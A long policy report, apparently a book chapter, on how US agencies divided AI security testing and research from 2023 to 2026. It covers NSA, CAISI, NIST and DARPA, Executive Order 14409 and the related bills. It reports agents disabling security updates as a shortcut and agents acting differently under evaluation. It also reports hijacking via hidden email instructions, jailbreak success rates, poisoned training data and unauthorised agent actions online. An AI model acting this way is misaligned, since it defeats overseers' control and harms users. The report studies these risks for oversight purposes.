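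| Someone replaces training images | Compare fingerprints | Whether the fingerprints match |
| A hidden instruction in an email misleads an agent | Filter inputs and limit permissions | The permissions, but not whether the filter will catch the next trick |
| An agent turns off security updates to keep a server running | Test for shortcuts and require approval | The approval rule, but not whether the agent will find another shortcut |

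The last example comes from the 2026 guidance on agents. If the operator tells an agent to keep a server running as much as possible, the agent may disable updates because they require a restart. It would be following its instructions, with no attacker involved. The 2024 sheet's section on monitoring "model behavior" was mostly about tampering and attempts to extract data, but NSA (2026) named misaligned goals and deception among the risks of agents.

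The guidance on behaviour is strongest on permissions, which work like the barrier around the Little Bird's camera software. An agent that can't change update settings can't disable updates, whether an attacker tricked it into trying or it found the shortcut by itself. The advice has the same limit as that barrier, since an agent with the right permissions can still write a program with a subtle flaw.

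For those cases the agencies mostly recommend tests, monitoring and human review. They suggest having agents check one another's work, though copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. They want organisations to test agents for shortcuts and unexpected abilities, but warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. They concede that gaps in current methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

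The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that organisations should handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity programmes, because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. This is sensible advice about who should be in charge, since a separate AI team might forget to install updates and the security team already knows how to manage permissions. But the security team may not know how to tell whether an agent is deceiving it.

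The agencies respond to this uncertainty by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Following this advice would prevent much of the harm, but organisations have the most reason to ignore it, since the valuable tasks are often the risky ones. NSA's own department is an example. A few months before NSA co-signed the advice, Rudd told senators that he would "embrace and accelerate" the military's adoption of AI, and wrote that it was urgent to bring secure and reliable AI into all military operations.

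## Dividing AI research and testing among the agencies, 2023–2026

In its guides, NSA advises organisations to test the AI systems they use, but a hospital or a small contractor cannot find out whether a new model could help someone make a nerve agent. From 2023, two administrations tried to decide which agencies should do such testing and which should fund the research behind it.

### Who was to test for which risk

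The AI Safety Institute at NIST had no power to demand access to models, so it needed developers to agree. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it evaluate their models before and after release, and FedScoop described the national security memorandum that President Biden signed that October as following on from those agreements. In it, the White House told the institute to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, if developers cooperated, and assigned tests that depended on classified information to other agencies.

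| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI Safety Institute | NSA's AI Security Center, within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | Department of Energy, within 120 days |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute | A joint plan within 210 days and a pilot project at the Department of Energy within 270 |
| A model that acts maliciously by itself or builds other dangerous models | AI Safety Institute | None assigned |

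NIST could not have run all of these tests alone, because a good test of nuclear knowledge needs questions whose answers the law restricts, and the Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The department's testers were to try models both unmodified and with changes that might make them more capable. The arrangement was vaguest for biology and chemistry. Under the memorandum, the Department of Homeland Security draws up the plan with the Department of Energy and the institute, and the Department of Energy sets up the pilot project, although Lawfare summarised those risks as the job of Homeland Security.

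Every agency that tested a model had to send its results to the institute within 30 days, and the institute was the main channel for reporting the government's findings to developers. This put a civilian office between the companies and the intelligence agencies until Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA director the deciding role on hacking. Each agency, rather than the institute, had to evaluate the models that the government wanted to use for its own national security work.

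In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, with members from the Defense Department (including NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop tests and run exercises together. Working together made sense because the risks overlap. Someone might, for example, use a model first to break into a laboratory's network and then to understand the stolen files on a pathogen.

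The memorandum came late in Biden's term. All the testing deadlines in the table fell after he left office on 20 January 2025, so the next administration had to decide how much of the plan to carry out.

### A new mission, mostly with the same tests

The institute's subjects changed when it became CAISI in June 2025. Its six tasks still include testing American frontier models for skill in hacking and weapons work, and they add the assessment of foreign models. The memorandum had also asked for guidance on social harms, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people, but the six tasks don't mention these.

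The AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept CAISI in the lead on testing. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), CAISI should evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and hacking. The plan changed research more, recommending one programme led by DARPA, where the memorandum had told eight agencies to prioritise AI safety research and suggested subjects including interpretability and formal methods. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* points out that the plan only recommends actions and is not an executive order.

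Researchers at IAPS liked much of the plan but doubted that the agencies could carry it out. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien were excited that the plan mentioned CAISI, whose survival had been uncertain until six weeks earlier, 17 times. They warned that the centre needed adequate resources and that no statute protected it. Jenny Marron noted that budgets and staff had shrunk across the government, and that the first three executive orders to follow the plan dealt only with promoting AI, not with security. Jam Kraprayoon was concerned about the models the Pentagon buys for itself, because it had no testbeds or testing guidance designed for frontier systems, although it had just signed contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic.

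### How CAISI tests models

By May 2026 five developers had signed voluntary agreements with CAISI, and the centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Outsiders can't check that count or judge the quality of most of the work, because CAISI has published only a few of its results. Developers are more willing to hand over unreleased models if the weaknesses found won't be made public, and a detailed report on how a model helps with hacking would help hackers. But developers can leave the agreements whenever they like, which gives CAISI a reason to avoid annoying them.

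DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its models, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them. In a September 2025 report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 *benchmarks*, or standard sets of tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. On software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. One of the American models cost 35 percent less on average to reach a similar level of performance.

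CAISI also tested the models' security. In a *hijacking* test, an AI agent receives an ordinary task, such as sorting email, and one of the messages contains a hidden instruction to do something harmful, such as sending the user's password to a stranger. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed these instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents running on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

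A ratio of 12 is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 12 percent against 1 percent, or 96 against 8. The rates also depend on how hard the attackers try. In an experiment the safety institute described in January 2025, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time in hijacking an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A red team then developed new attacks against that model, the best of which succeeded 81 percent of the time. A low score in a hijacking test is therefore good evidence that an agent resists known attacks, but rather poor evidence about attacks developed later.

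CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The Action Plan had called for this kind of test. It is less convincing than the hijacking test because the result depends on somebody's list of what is misleading, whereas anyone can see whether an agent sent the password. Under the same plan, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is supposed to promote exports of American AI, so it benefits when Chinese models do badly. This conflict of interest is much milder than NSA's, but it is a good reason for CAISI to publish enough detail for other laboratories to repeat its tests.

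### NIST's tests on held-back data

CAISI looks mainly for dangerous abilities in AI models, while another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, measures how well models do useful work. On 27 July 2026 the division announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), whose first three tasks require models to analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026).

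To keep its questions out of training data, AITE brings the model to the data:

1. A data provider gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can obtain, along with a task to perform on it.
2. A developer submits a model.
3. NIST runs the model on the data in a closed environment and calculates the score, using the same measure for every model.
4. NIST publishes the model's name and score on a public leaderboard, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

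The developer is given the score but not the questions. NIST promises to protect data and models as *controlled unclassified information*, a government category for sensitive material that isn't classified. The largest AI companies may still hesitate to hand over their models' weights, which are among their most valuable property.

Repeated submissions can make scores on held-back data misleading even if nobody leaks the data. Suppose a test has 400 questions and a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 70 percent right in the long run. Chance alone moves each score by about √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 74 percent on average, and the developer can advertise that version as an improvement. NIST's uncertainty estimates will help readers ignore small leads, but they don't correct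 for picking the best of many attempts. To correct for that, NIST would have to limit submissions or keep adding new questions. It would also have to watch for data providers that enter their own models, since they have the answers.

AITE is still small. NIST (2026) says in its road map that the programme started with three tests and one model's results, and that it hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting a model to do as well on new data or tasks as it did on AITE's tests. This sensible caution applies to most AI benchmarks.

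NIST also kept the consortium it had founded with the safety institute in 2023, which brought together more than 280 organisations and is now called the NIST AI Consortium. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, one of the consortium's six groups writes early drafts of testing standards to submit to private standards bodies, and another shares methods for measuring chemical and biological risks. These groups are the part of the AI arrangement closest to NIST's traditional work on standards.

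### What AI Forge wants to solve

DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced AI Forge in June 2026, almost a year after the Action Plan recommended the programme. They developed it with CAISI. Its research agenda came out of a January 2026 workshop where eight frontier AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. DARPA lists 15 challenges, five in each of three areas.

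| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision | Models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask for help | Tolerate poisoned training data |
| Trace a failure back through a long series of interactions | A reliable record of what a system consists of and where it came from | Resist attackers who learn from each attempt |
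| Produce explanations automatically and check that they are true | Agents that stay within set limits | Keep a group of agents working when an enemy controls some of them |
| Explain why an agent took a series of actions | Prompt correction of an agent that departs from its operator's intent | Protect models that keep learning while in use |
| Judge scientific results that go beyond what human experts know | Tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use | Measure robustness well enough to certify a system |

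**Interpretability.** DARPA's main complaint is that current methods mostly find correlations. Suppose a model sorts aerial photographs of lorries into military and civilian, and a researcher notices that an internal signal, apparently for mud, is strong whenever the model classifies a lorry as military. The researcher can test whether the signal causes that classification by suppressing it and seeing whether the classification changes. If it does, the army has learned that its model may mistake a muddy farm lorry for a target. Researchers can already do such experiments in some cases, and DARPA wants methods that let an operator predict what a large model will do in untested conditions.

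Another challenge assumes that the investigator can't look inside the model, as is usual for a customer. An agent may fail on its hundredth step because of something it read on the third, so DARPA wants tools that record the whole sequence and identify the step responsible. It also worries that automatic explanations may be fluent but false, and that operators would then trust a system more than if they had no explanation.

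The fifth challenge resembles the problem of the diamond in the vault. If an AI system produces chemistry that no chemist fully understands, there may be no known correct answer to check it against. DARPA suggests combining human and AI judges, and testing how reliable the judges are.

The control research is meant to produce AI that reliably does what its operators intend, within limits that others can audit, and that people can still direct as it becomes more capable. DARPA wants strong evidence that today's systems meet these goals, and groundwork for future systems.

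**Adversarial robustness.** DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee that a training dataset taken from the internet is clean. It notes that a small number of altered files can be enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and that this number doesn't grow with the dataset. If an attacker needs 250 files, for example, they are one in 4,000 in a dataset of a million files but one in four million in a dataset of a billion, where they are much harder to find. The challenge is therefore to limit how much any suspect part of the data can influence the model.

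The challenge on continual learning rests on DARPA's debatable position that the benefits of a model learning while in use outweigh the risks. Such a model can adapt to an enemy's tactics, but the enemy can also feed it misleading data. DARPA may be right about a system that recognises radar signals, but this is less obvious for one that can fire a weapon, because a model that keeps learning may no longer be the one that the evaluators tested.

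DARPA plans to revise the list every six months, much more often than NIST revises its frameworks. The field changes quickly enough to justify this, but each research project lasts up to a year, so the list could change twice before a team finishes.

### The forum, the money and the schedule

A forum of universities, AI companies and government agencies is to choose and guide the research. Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the forum. Universities submit proposals of up to five pages. A governing council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then selects the winners, who show their results to the council after 12 months.

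DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a call for information from universities, mentions several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more each. The cap per project in the first round was $1.5 million, not counting computing, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the forum's website. DARPA has not published a total, but six projects at the cap would cost $9 million, roughly what it paid the top three teams in the AI Cyber Challenge.

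A budget of $1.5 million is enough to try out an idea but not to carry out a project on the scale of seL4. At $200,000 per person-year, it pays for 7.5 person-years, while seL4 took about 25. Graduate students are cheaper, and a good result in interpretability may need only a few clever people. But the lead researcher has to commit only 20 percent of their time, and HACMS needed several years to get from a toy quadcopter to a helicopter.

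DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its call. In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, 13 government sponsors, no active projects and no published results. The list of sponsors included the intelligence community as a whole but didn't name NSA. On 24 October, DARPA's programme page still mentioned no awards. New calls are due about every six months, and universities that aren't selected can apply again.

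The rules encourage teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so a company, a rival university or CAISI could use it without paying. But national laboratories can't take part, which excludes the Department of Energy's weapons experts, and only American citizens and permanent residents may lead a project.

### What changes when companies have the expertise

As it did with HACMS, DARPA is paying for research that it believes industry neglects. It is right about some of the 15 challenges. Few commercial customers need a group of agents that keeps working after an enemy has captured some of them, or a system that separates secrets by classification level. DARPA is less clearly right about others. A bank loses money if a criminal hijacks its agent, so AI companies have good reason to work on hijacking, and several of them employ large teams on interpretability. On those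 subjects, public money adds most if it pays for results that a company might not publish, such as evidence that its own method fails.

In July 2025, several researchers at IAPS said what they wanted from DARPA. O'Brien's hope for work on how several AI systems interact has partly come true, since one robustness challenge covers that subject. Bill Anderson-Samways wanted DARPA to fund the security of AI hardware and its supply chain, because the government planned data centres that could withstand the most capable foreign attackers. None of the 15 challenges is about hardware, which is a significant omission because even a verified barrier around a model relies on the chips it runs on.

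Others have welcomed AI Forge itself. The people who posted DARPA's letter to universities on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, under the title *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, called the programme "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research used in government and the military. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Matthew Marge, who runs the programme, makes a more practical argument, quoted by NSF, that companies have the large models and computers, universities do deep research and train people, and some research needs both.

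His argument also shows how much the starting position has changed since the 1970s, when ARPA and the Air Force paid for much of the early work on computer security and employed some of the people who understood it best. The American Institute of Physics, in its coverage of the 2024 memorandum, quoted the observation that government agencies funded a large share of AI work in the 20th century but that private firms had driven much of the past decade's progress. The government now has to attract those firms, and DARPA tells them that AI Forge will improve their credibility in national security, give them access to talented academics, and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI.

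The companies know best where their models fail, and they are more likely to use methods they helped to choose, as NIST found with its Cybersecurity Framework. But some of the research is meant to produce the tests that will decide whether the military can buy their products. The companies helped choose the challenges, and DARPA told universities that company representatives who join the forum may also review the universities' submissions. A company could, without any bad intent, prefer research on weaknesses it has already fixed. CAISI's participation helps only if its staff know enough to object, which was the lesson of Dual EC.

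Access to the models is another difficulty. The HACMS red team had complete documentation and source code. AI Forge promises universities access to frontier models and computing, provided through the cloud in the first round. Researchers can study how a model behaves by sending it questions through the cloud, but to suppress a signal inside it, they need the weights or a company willing to run the experiment. They could use an open model instead, but someone would then have to check whether the finding also holds for the most capable closed models, and only the companies that own them can do that or allow it.

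## The dispute over who should judge frontier models, June–December 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Mythos and similar models could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders could repair them. Anthropic voluntarily gave a preview version to about 150 organisations so they could start repairs before criminals and foreign governments found the same flaws. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, offers developers a way to let the government examine such models first. The NSA director decides which models qualify, and NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

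Trump had rejected a stricter order in May, hours before the planned signing ceremony, because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. That version gave the government 90 days. David Sacks, who advised him on AI and had reportedly led the opposition to it, called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release.

### Section 3, step by step

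The procedure is in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave the agencies 60 days to set it up.

1. The Treasury, NSA and CISA build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. They consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST.
2. The same agencies determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
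3. The NSA director makes "such a determination", in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and others in the Department of War.
4. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
5. Developers and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

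Readers have interpreted the ambiguous phrase "such a determination" in different ways. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the agencies set the threshold together and the NSA director judges each model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu assumes that the director does both. A letter of 26 June from Senator Budd's office (2026) gives the director another task, deciding when to share test results with developers. The phrase follows an instruction to "determine the threshold", which supports Liu's reading. But somebody must also apply the threshold, and the order names nobody other than the director to do so.

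NIST is not on the list of those the director consults at step 3. It can comment on the test's design, but it has no guaranteed say in whether a particular model counts as dangerous.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer wants to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 September and sell it to everyone in October. The government could start testing on 2 August, and the developer would have all of September to act on what the government and those companies found.

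The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that the label is still compulsory. NSA applies it after a test that the company can't see or contest, and the only thing the company can refuse is access. Koopman is right that the label is compulsory, though the order attaches no penalty to it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had also used compulsion, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. Companies deciding whether to volunteer will probably take that into account. According to the same analysis, the order could fall short if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risks. The order relies on existing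 budgets, and a government store of sensitive details about models would attract spies.

### The companion memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which concerns the government's own use of AI for intelligence and war. It gave NSA several tasks, most of them due by 3 October and shared with the Department of War or the Director of National Intelligence:

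- to form partnerships, through its AI Security Center, with companies that want help in protecting their models, which may include sharing intelligence on threats, attacking the models together as a test, and vetting staff;
- to write standard methods for testing AI systems used in national security;
- to draft a strategy for managing AI risks, with basic security practices for all national security agencies;
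- to start exchanges through which those agencies can share data and models.

NSA also advises on a plan for secure computing centres and a test range for military and intelligence AI.

These tasks mostly stay within NSA's long-standing responsibility for national security systems. The memorandum changed CAISI's position by rescinding President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which had made CAISI's predecessor the main channel for reporting test results to developers. Trump addressed the new memorandum to 15 officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees NIST and CAISI.

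The memorandum also directs agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay", so NSA is a customer for the models that its director judges.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI's position had been weakening since the spring. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page section about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

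On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the pause as part of a dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. Hickok called the pause censorship of a civilian body whose job includes public work.

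Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two of the president's advisers about the report. He supported the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure and praised NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise", but asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and publish its research where possible. He pointed out that CAISI had warned American developers about insecure Chinese models in its reports on DeepSeek. This is a strong argument for at least a partial exception to the pause, because anyone can download those models, and a report on their weaknesses reveals no American company's secrets.

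Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on the 20th. The department made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of CAISI as well, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

### The August framework

The test and the voluntary framework were due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework was complete, but wouldn't describe it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies.

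Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from people who were briefed at those meetings and spoke to reporters anonymously. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

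Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the results more relevant, since testers see roughly what customers will get, but developers learn of serious problems late, when fixing them would delay the launch.

The framework excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and Axios' sources said it also includes a statement that it does not restrict them after release. On the day officials told the companies this, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's first choice (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*). The administration argues that open models lower costs, help academic research, and let companies use AI without sending sensitive data to others.

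These are real benefits, but they are poor reasons to skip a voluntary test. If a company learns after release that its closed model helps criminals, it can change the model or switch it off. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models. The exclusion does less harm while the most capable models are closed. Officials may have seen the problem, because they told companies they were considering extending the test to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

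The order classifies the test but not the framework, yet the White House won't publicly release the framework. A White House official said the government doesn't have to broadcast something merely because it is unclassified. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the White House had not disclosed how it would share the results.

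In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), critics said the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A small developer that doesn't know the rules can't plan for them, and a utility that wants early access doesn't know how to qualify. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Keeping the test questions secret protects the test, but that reason doesn't apply to rules on confidentiality or on choosing partners.

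Later in August NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* says that "access" could mean a subscription, a copy on a government network, or a security test. Kosiba didn't say whether any company had given NSA an unreleased model, and his remarks don't show that the voluntary programme was running.

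### CAISI at the end of 2026

In November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that CAISI, by then officially CAISSI, still had no permanent director and was not publishing research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. At $200,000 per person-year, this would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

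Two former officials also told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions, so the claim, though plausible, is unconfirmed. Critics fear political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and money.

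In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists other leaders from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, but none from NIST. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief showed that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy.

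### What Congress did

Members of Congress proposed strengthening CAISI, NSA and CISA in different bills. On the day Trump signed the order, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) circulated a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which included a section on CAISI. Later that month, the House Science Committee drafted text for a permanent centre at NIST.

The same two representatives, a Republican and a Democrat, also wrote the FRONTIER Act. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pressed for a September committee vote on the bill and, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, for added language on containing AI. At the end of November Trahan was still rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico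 report that her version would require more reporting of safety incidents, and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, wanted to give NSA much more power. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make the review compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Commerce Department would write the rules. Developers would have to give NSA access to a covered model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for skills in hacking and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. In general, a developer could release the model only after carrying out NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government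 missed its deadline.

That last provision would protect companies from government delays, which had been a serious problem with the Orange Book. It would also let a dangerous model through if NSA were short of staff.

House Republicans introduced four more bills that would assign work to CISA. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, one would create a board at CISA, with no regulatory power, to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. On 1 December the Gottheimer bill was still with two House committees. The new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, was due to meet in January.

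### Who wants what

The dispute has more than two sides, because several people want to combine NSA's knowledge with some outside check.

| Who | Preferred arrangement |
|---|---|
| The Trump administration | NSA decides which models are covered, and companies choose whether to give access |
| Gottheimer and Lawler | NSA reviews models before release, and companies must comply |
| Budd | NSA and CAISI work together, and CAISI publishes what it can |
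| Liu, for the Federation of American Scientists | Outside research centres check the assessments, government agencies make the final decision, and NIST publishes the criteria for trusted partners |
| OpenAI | A civilian agency evaluates models, with more money and support for CAISI |
| Hickok | The government adopts a strong public standard for evaluating AI |

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. This is a good argument against relying on private testers but a weaker one against CAISI, because the government could clear its staff and Congress could raise its budget, as OpenAI has asked.

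However, NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers is hard to buy. To set a sensible threshold, a tester has to know what attackers can already do. A model that can break into a certain kind of power company network in a week is a serious danger if a hostile intelligence service needs three months. If the service can already do it in a day, the model adds little to that threat, though it may still help criminals. CAISI would have to ask NSA, which may know how long the service needs.

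Secrecy is partly justified too. Hickok, one of the order's sharpest critics, grants that a classified test keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that the order's secrecy goes much further. It doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give GAO a role, and smaller companies and researchers can't find out how NSA set the threshold or whether it applies it consistently. Liu argues that if NSA both sets the standard and applies it, nobody with the relevant technical knowledge is in a position to catch its mistakes.

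Cairncross responds to calls for regulation by saying that formal rules would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. He prefers a flexible exchange of information between companies and the government. The pace of change in AI is a fair reason not to write detailed test methods into law, but it doesn't explain why the government can't publish a summary of its results. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute announced that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, and described the worst case. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Americans learned about American models from a British agency while CAISI was not publishing.

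Hickok expects that very few foreign governments will trust NSA to certify AI systems for their use, and that secret decisions will push allies towards other suppliers. This would damage the administration's own plan to spread American AI abroad.

The order asks NSA to identify dangerous models, not to certify that a model is safe. A foreign government could reasonably believe NSA when it labels an American company's product dangerous, since the label embarrasses the company and brings NSA no obvious gain. The absence of a label is much less informative, because it could mean that the model is harmless, that NSA hasn't tested it, or that NSA would like foreigners to use it.

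The order covers hacking. CAISI also examines model skills that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and Hickok wants attention to privacy, civil liberties and public safety. NSA's expertise in computers and codes doesn't support the part of Gottheimer's bill that would have the agency judge weapons chemistry as well. The Department of Energy and CAISI have better claims to that role.

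Testing a model's hacking skill also uncovers software flaws. A civilian tester has every reason to report them to the manufacturers, while NSA may prefer to keep some for its own use, as it reportedly did with the Windows flaw later used in the WannaCry attack.

NSA already faces this conflict. According to Defense One, the *New York Times* reported that the agency was trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury and including NSA, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, but it doesn't require NSA to hand over what it finds during a model test. Any limits on how NSA may use a company's model would be in the August framework, which outsiders can't read. The administration could easily answer this objection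 by publishing those limits.

Both NSA and CAISI answer to the president, so moving the decision to a civilian agency would not by itself make it independent of politics. The White House removed one CAISI director within days, and officials apparently stopped the centre's reports with an instruction. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and the influence of outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. CAISI needs legal protection and a duty to publish if it is to contradict the White House.

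Liu's compromise would use federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They already work for the agencies that are building the test, have secure facilities, and don't take money from AI developers. The idea has a precedent, since evaluation teams under the Orange Book also included staff from such centres. The centres would be well placed to catch technical mistakes, but less likely to resist NSA on policy, because they depend on contracts with the Pentagon, which NSA is part of.

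### Comparison with the 1980s

Hickok and others who object to an intelligence agency judging frontier models can point to a precedent in the fight over NSDD-145, a 1984 directive that Congress partly reversed with the Computer Security Act of 1987.

| | NSDD-145 (1984) | Computer Security Act (1987) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The president | Congress | The president |
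| Subject | Government systems with classified or "sensitive" information | Standards for civilian federal computers | Hacking skills of AI models, mostly from private companies |
| NSA's role | Its director approves security standards | Technical adviser | Its director decides which models are covered |
| Role of NIST (formerly the Bureau) | Needs a steering group's approval for its standards | Writes the standards | Consulted on the test and the framework |
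| Private companies | NSA can encourage and advise them | Outside the standards, except as contractors | Can refuse access but not the label |

Both presidents put the NSA director above the Commerce Department's experts without asking Congress, and both left the central term undefined. In 1985 GAO worried that nobody had defined "sensitive", and in 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that the order didn't define "covered frontier model". They also chose NSA for similar reasons, as it knew the attackers and already employed the specialists.

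The 2026 order is in one sense more modest than NSDD-145, which threatened to reach into the daily work of civilian departments. The order gives NSA no authority over how those departments use AI. It concerns one kind of ability in commercial products, and it can't compel the companies that sell them to cooperate.

The 1987 settlement is also hard to copy. Congress could then divide computers by use, but the same AI model may write code for a bank and search for weaknesses in a foreign network, so there is no separate civilian model to assign to NIST.

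The 1987 act gave NIST responsibility for civilian computer standards, but NSA's centre went on grading commercial products for another decade. The precedent therefore supports having a civilian agency write the test method more than it supports having one run the tests. If the government followed it closely, NIST would publish the method and explain what the threshold means, while NSA would run the tests using secret questions. Companies could then at least argue about the criteria, as they did under the Orange Book.

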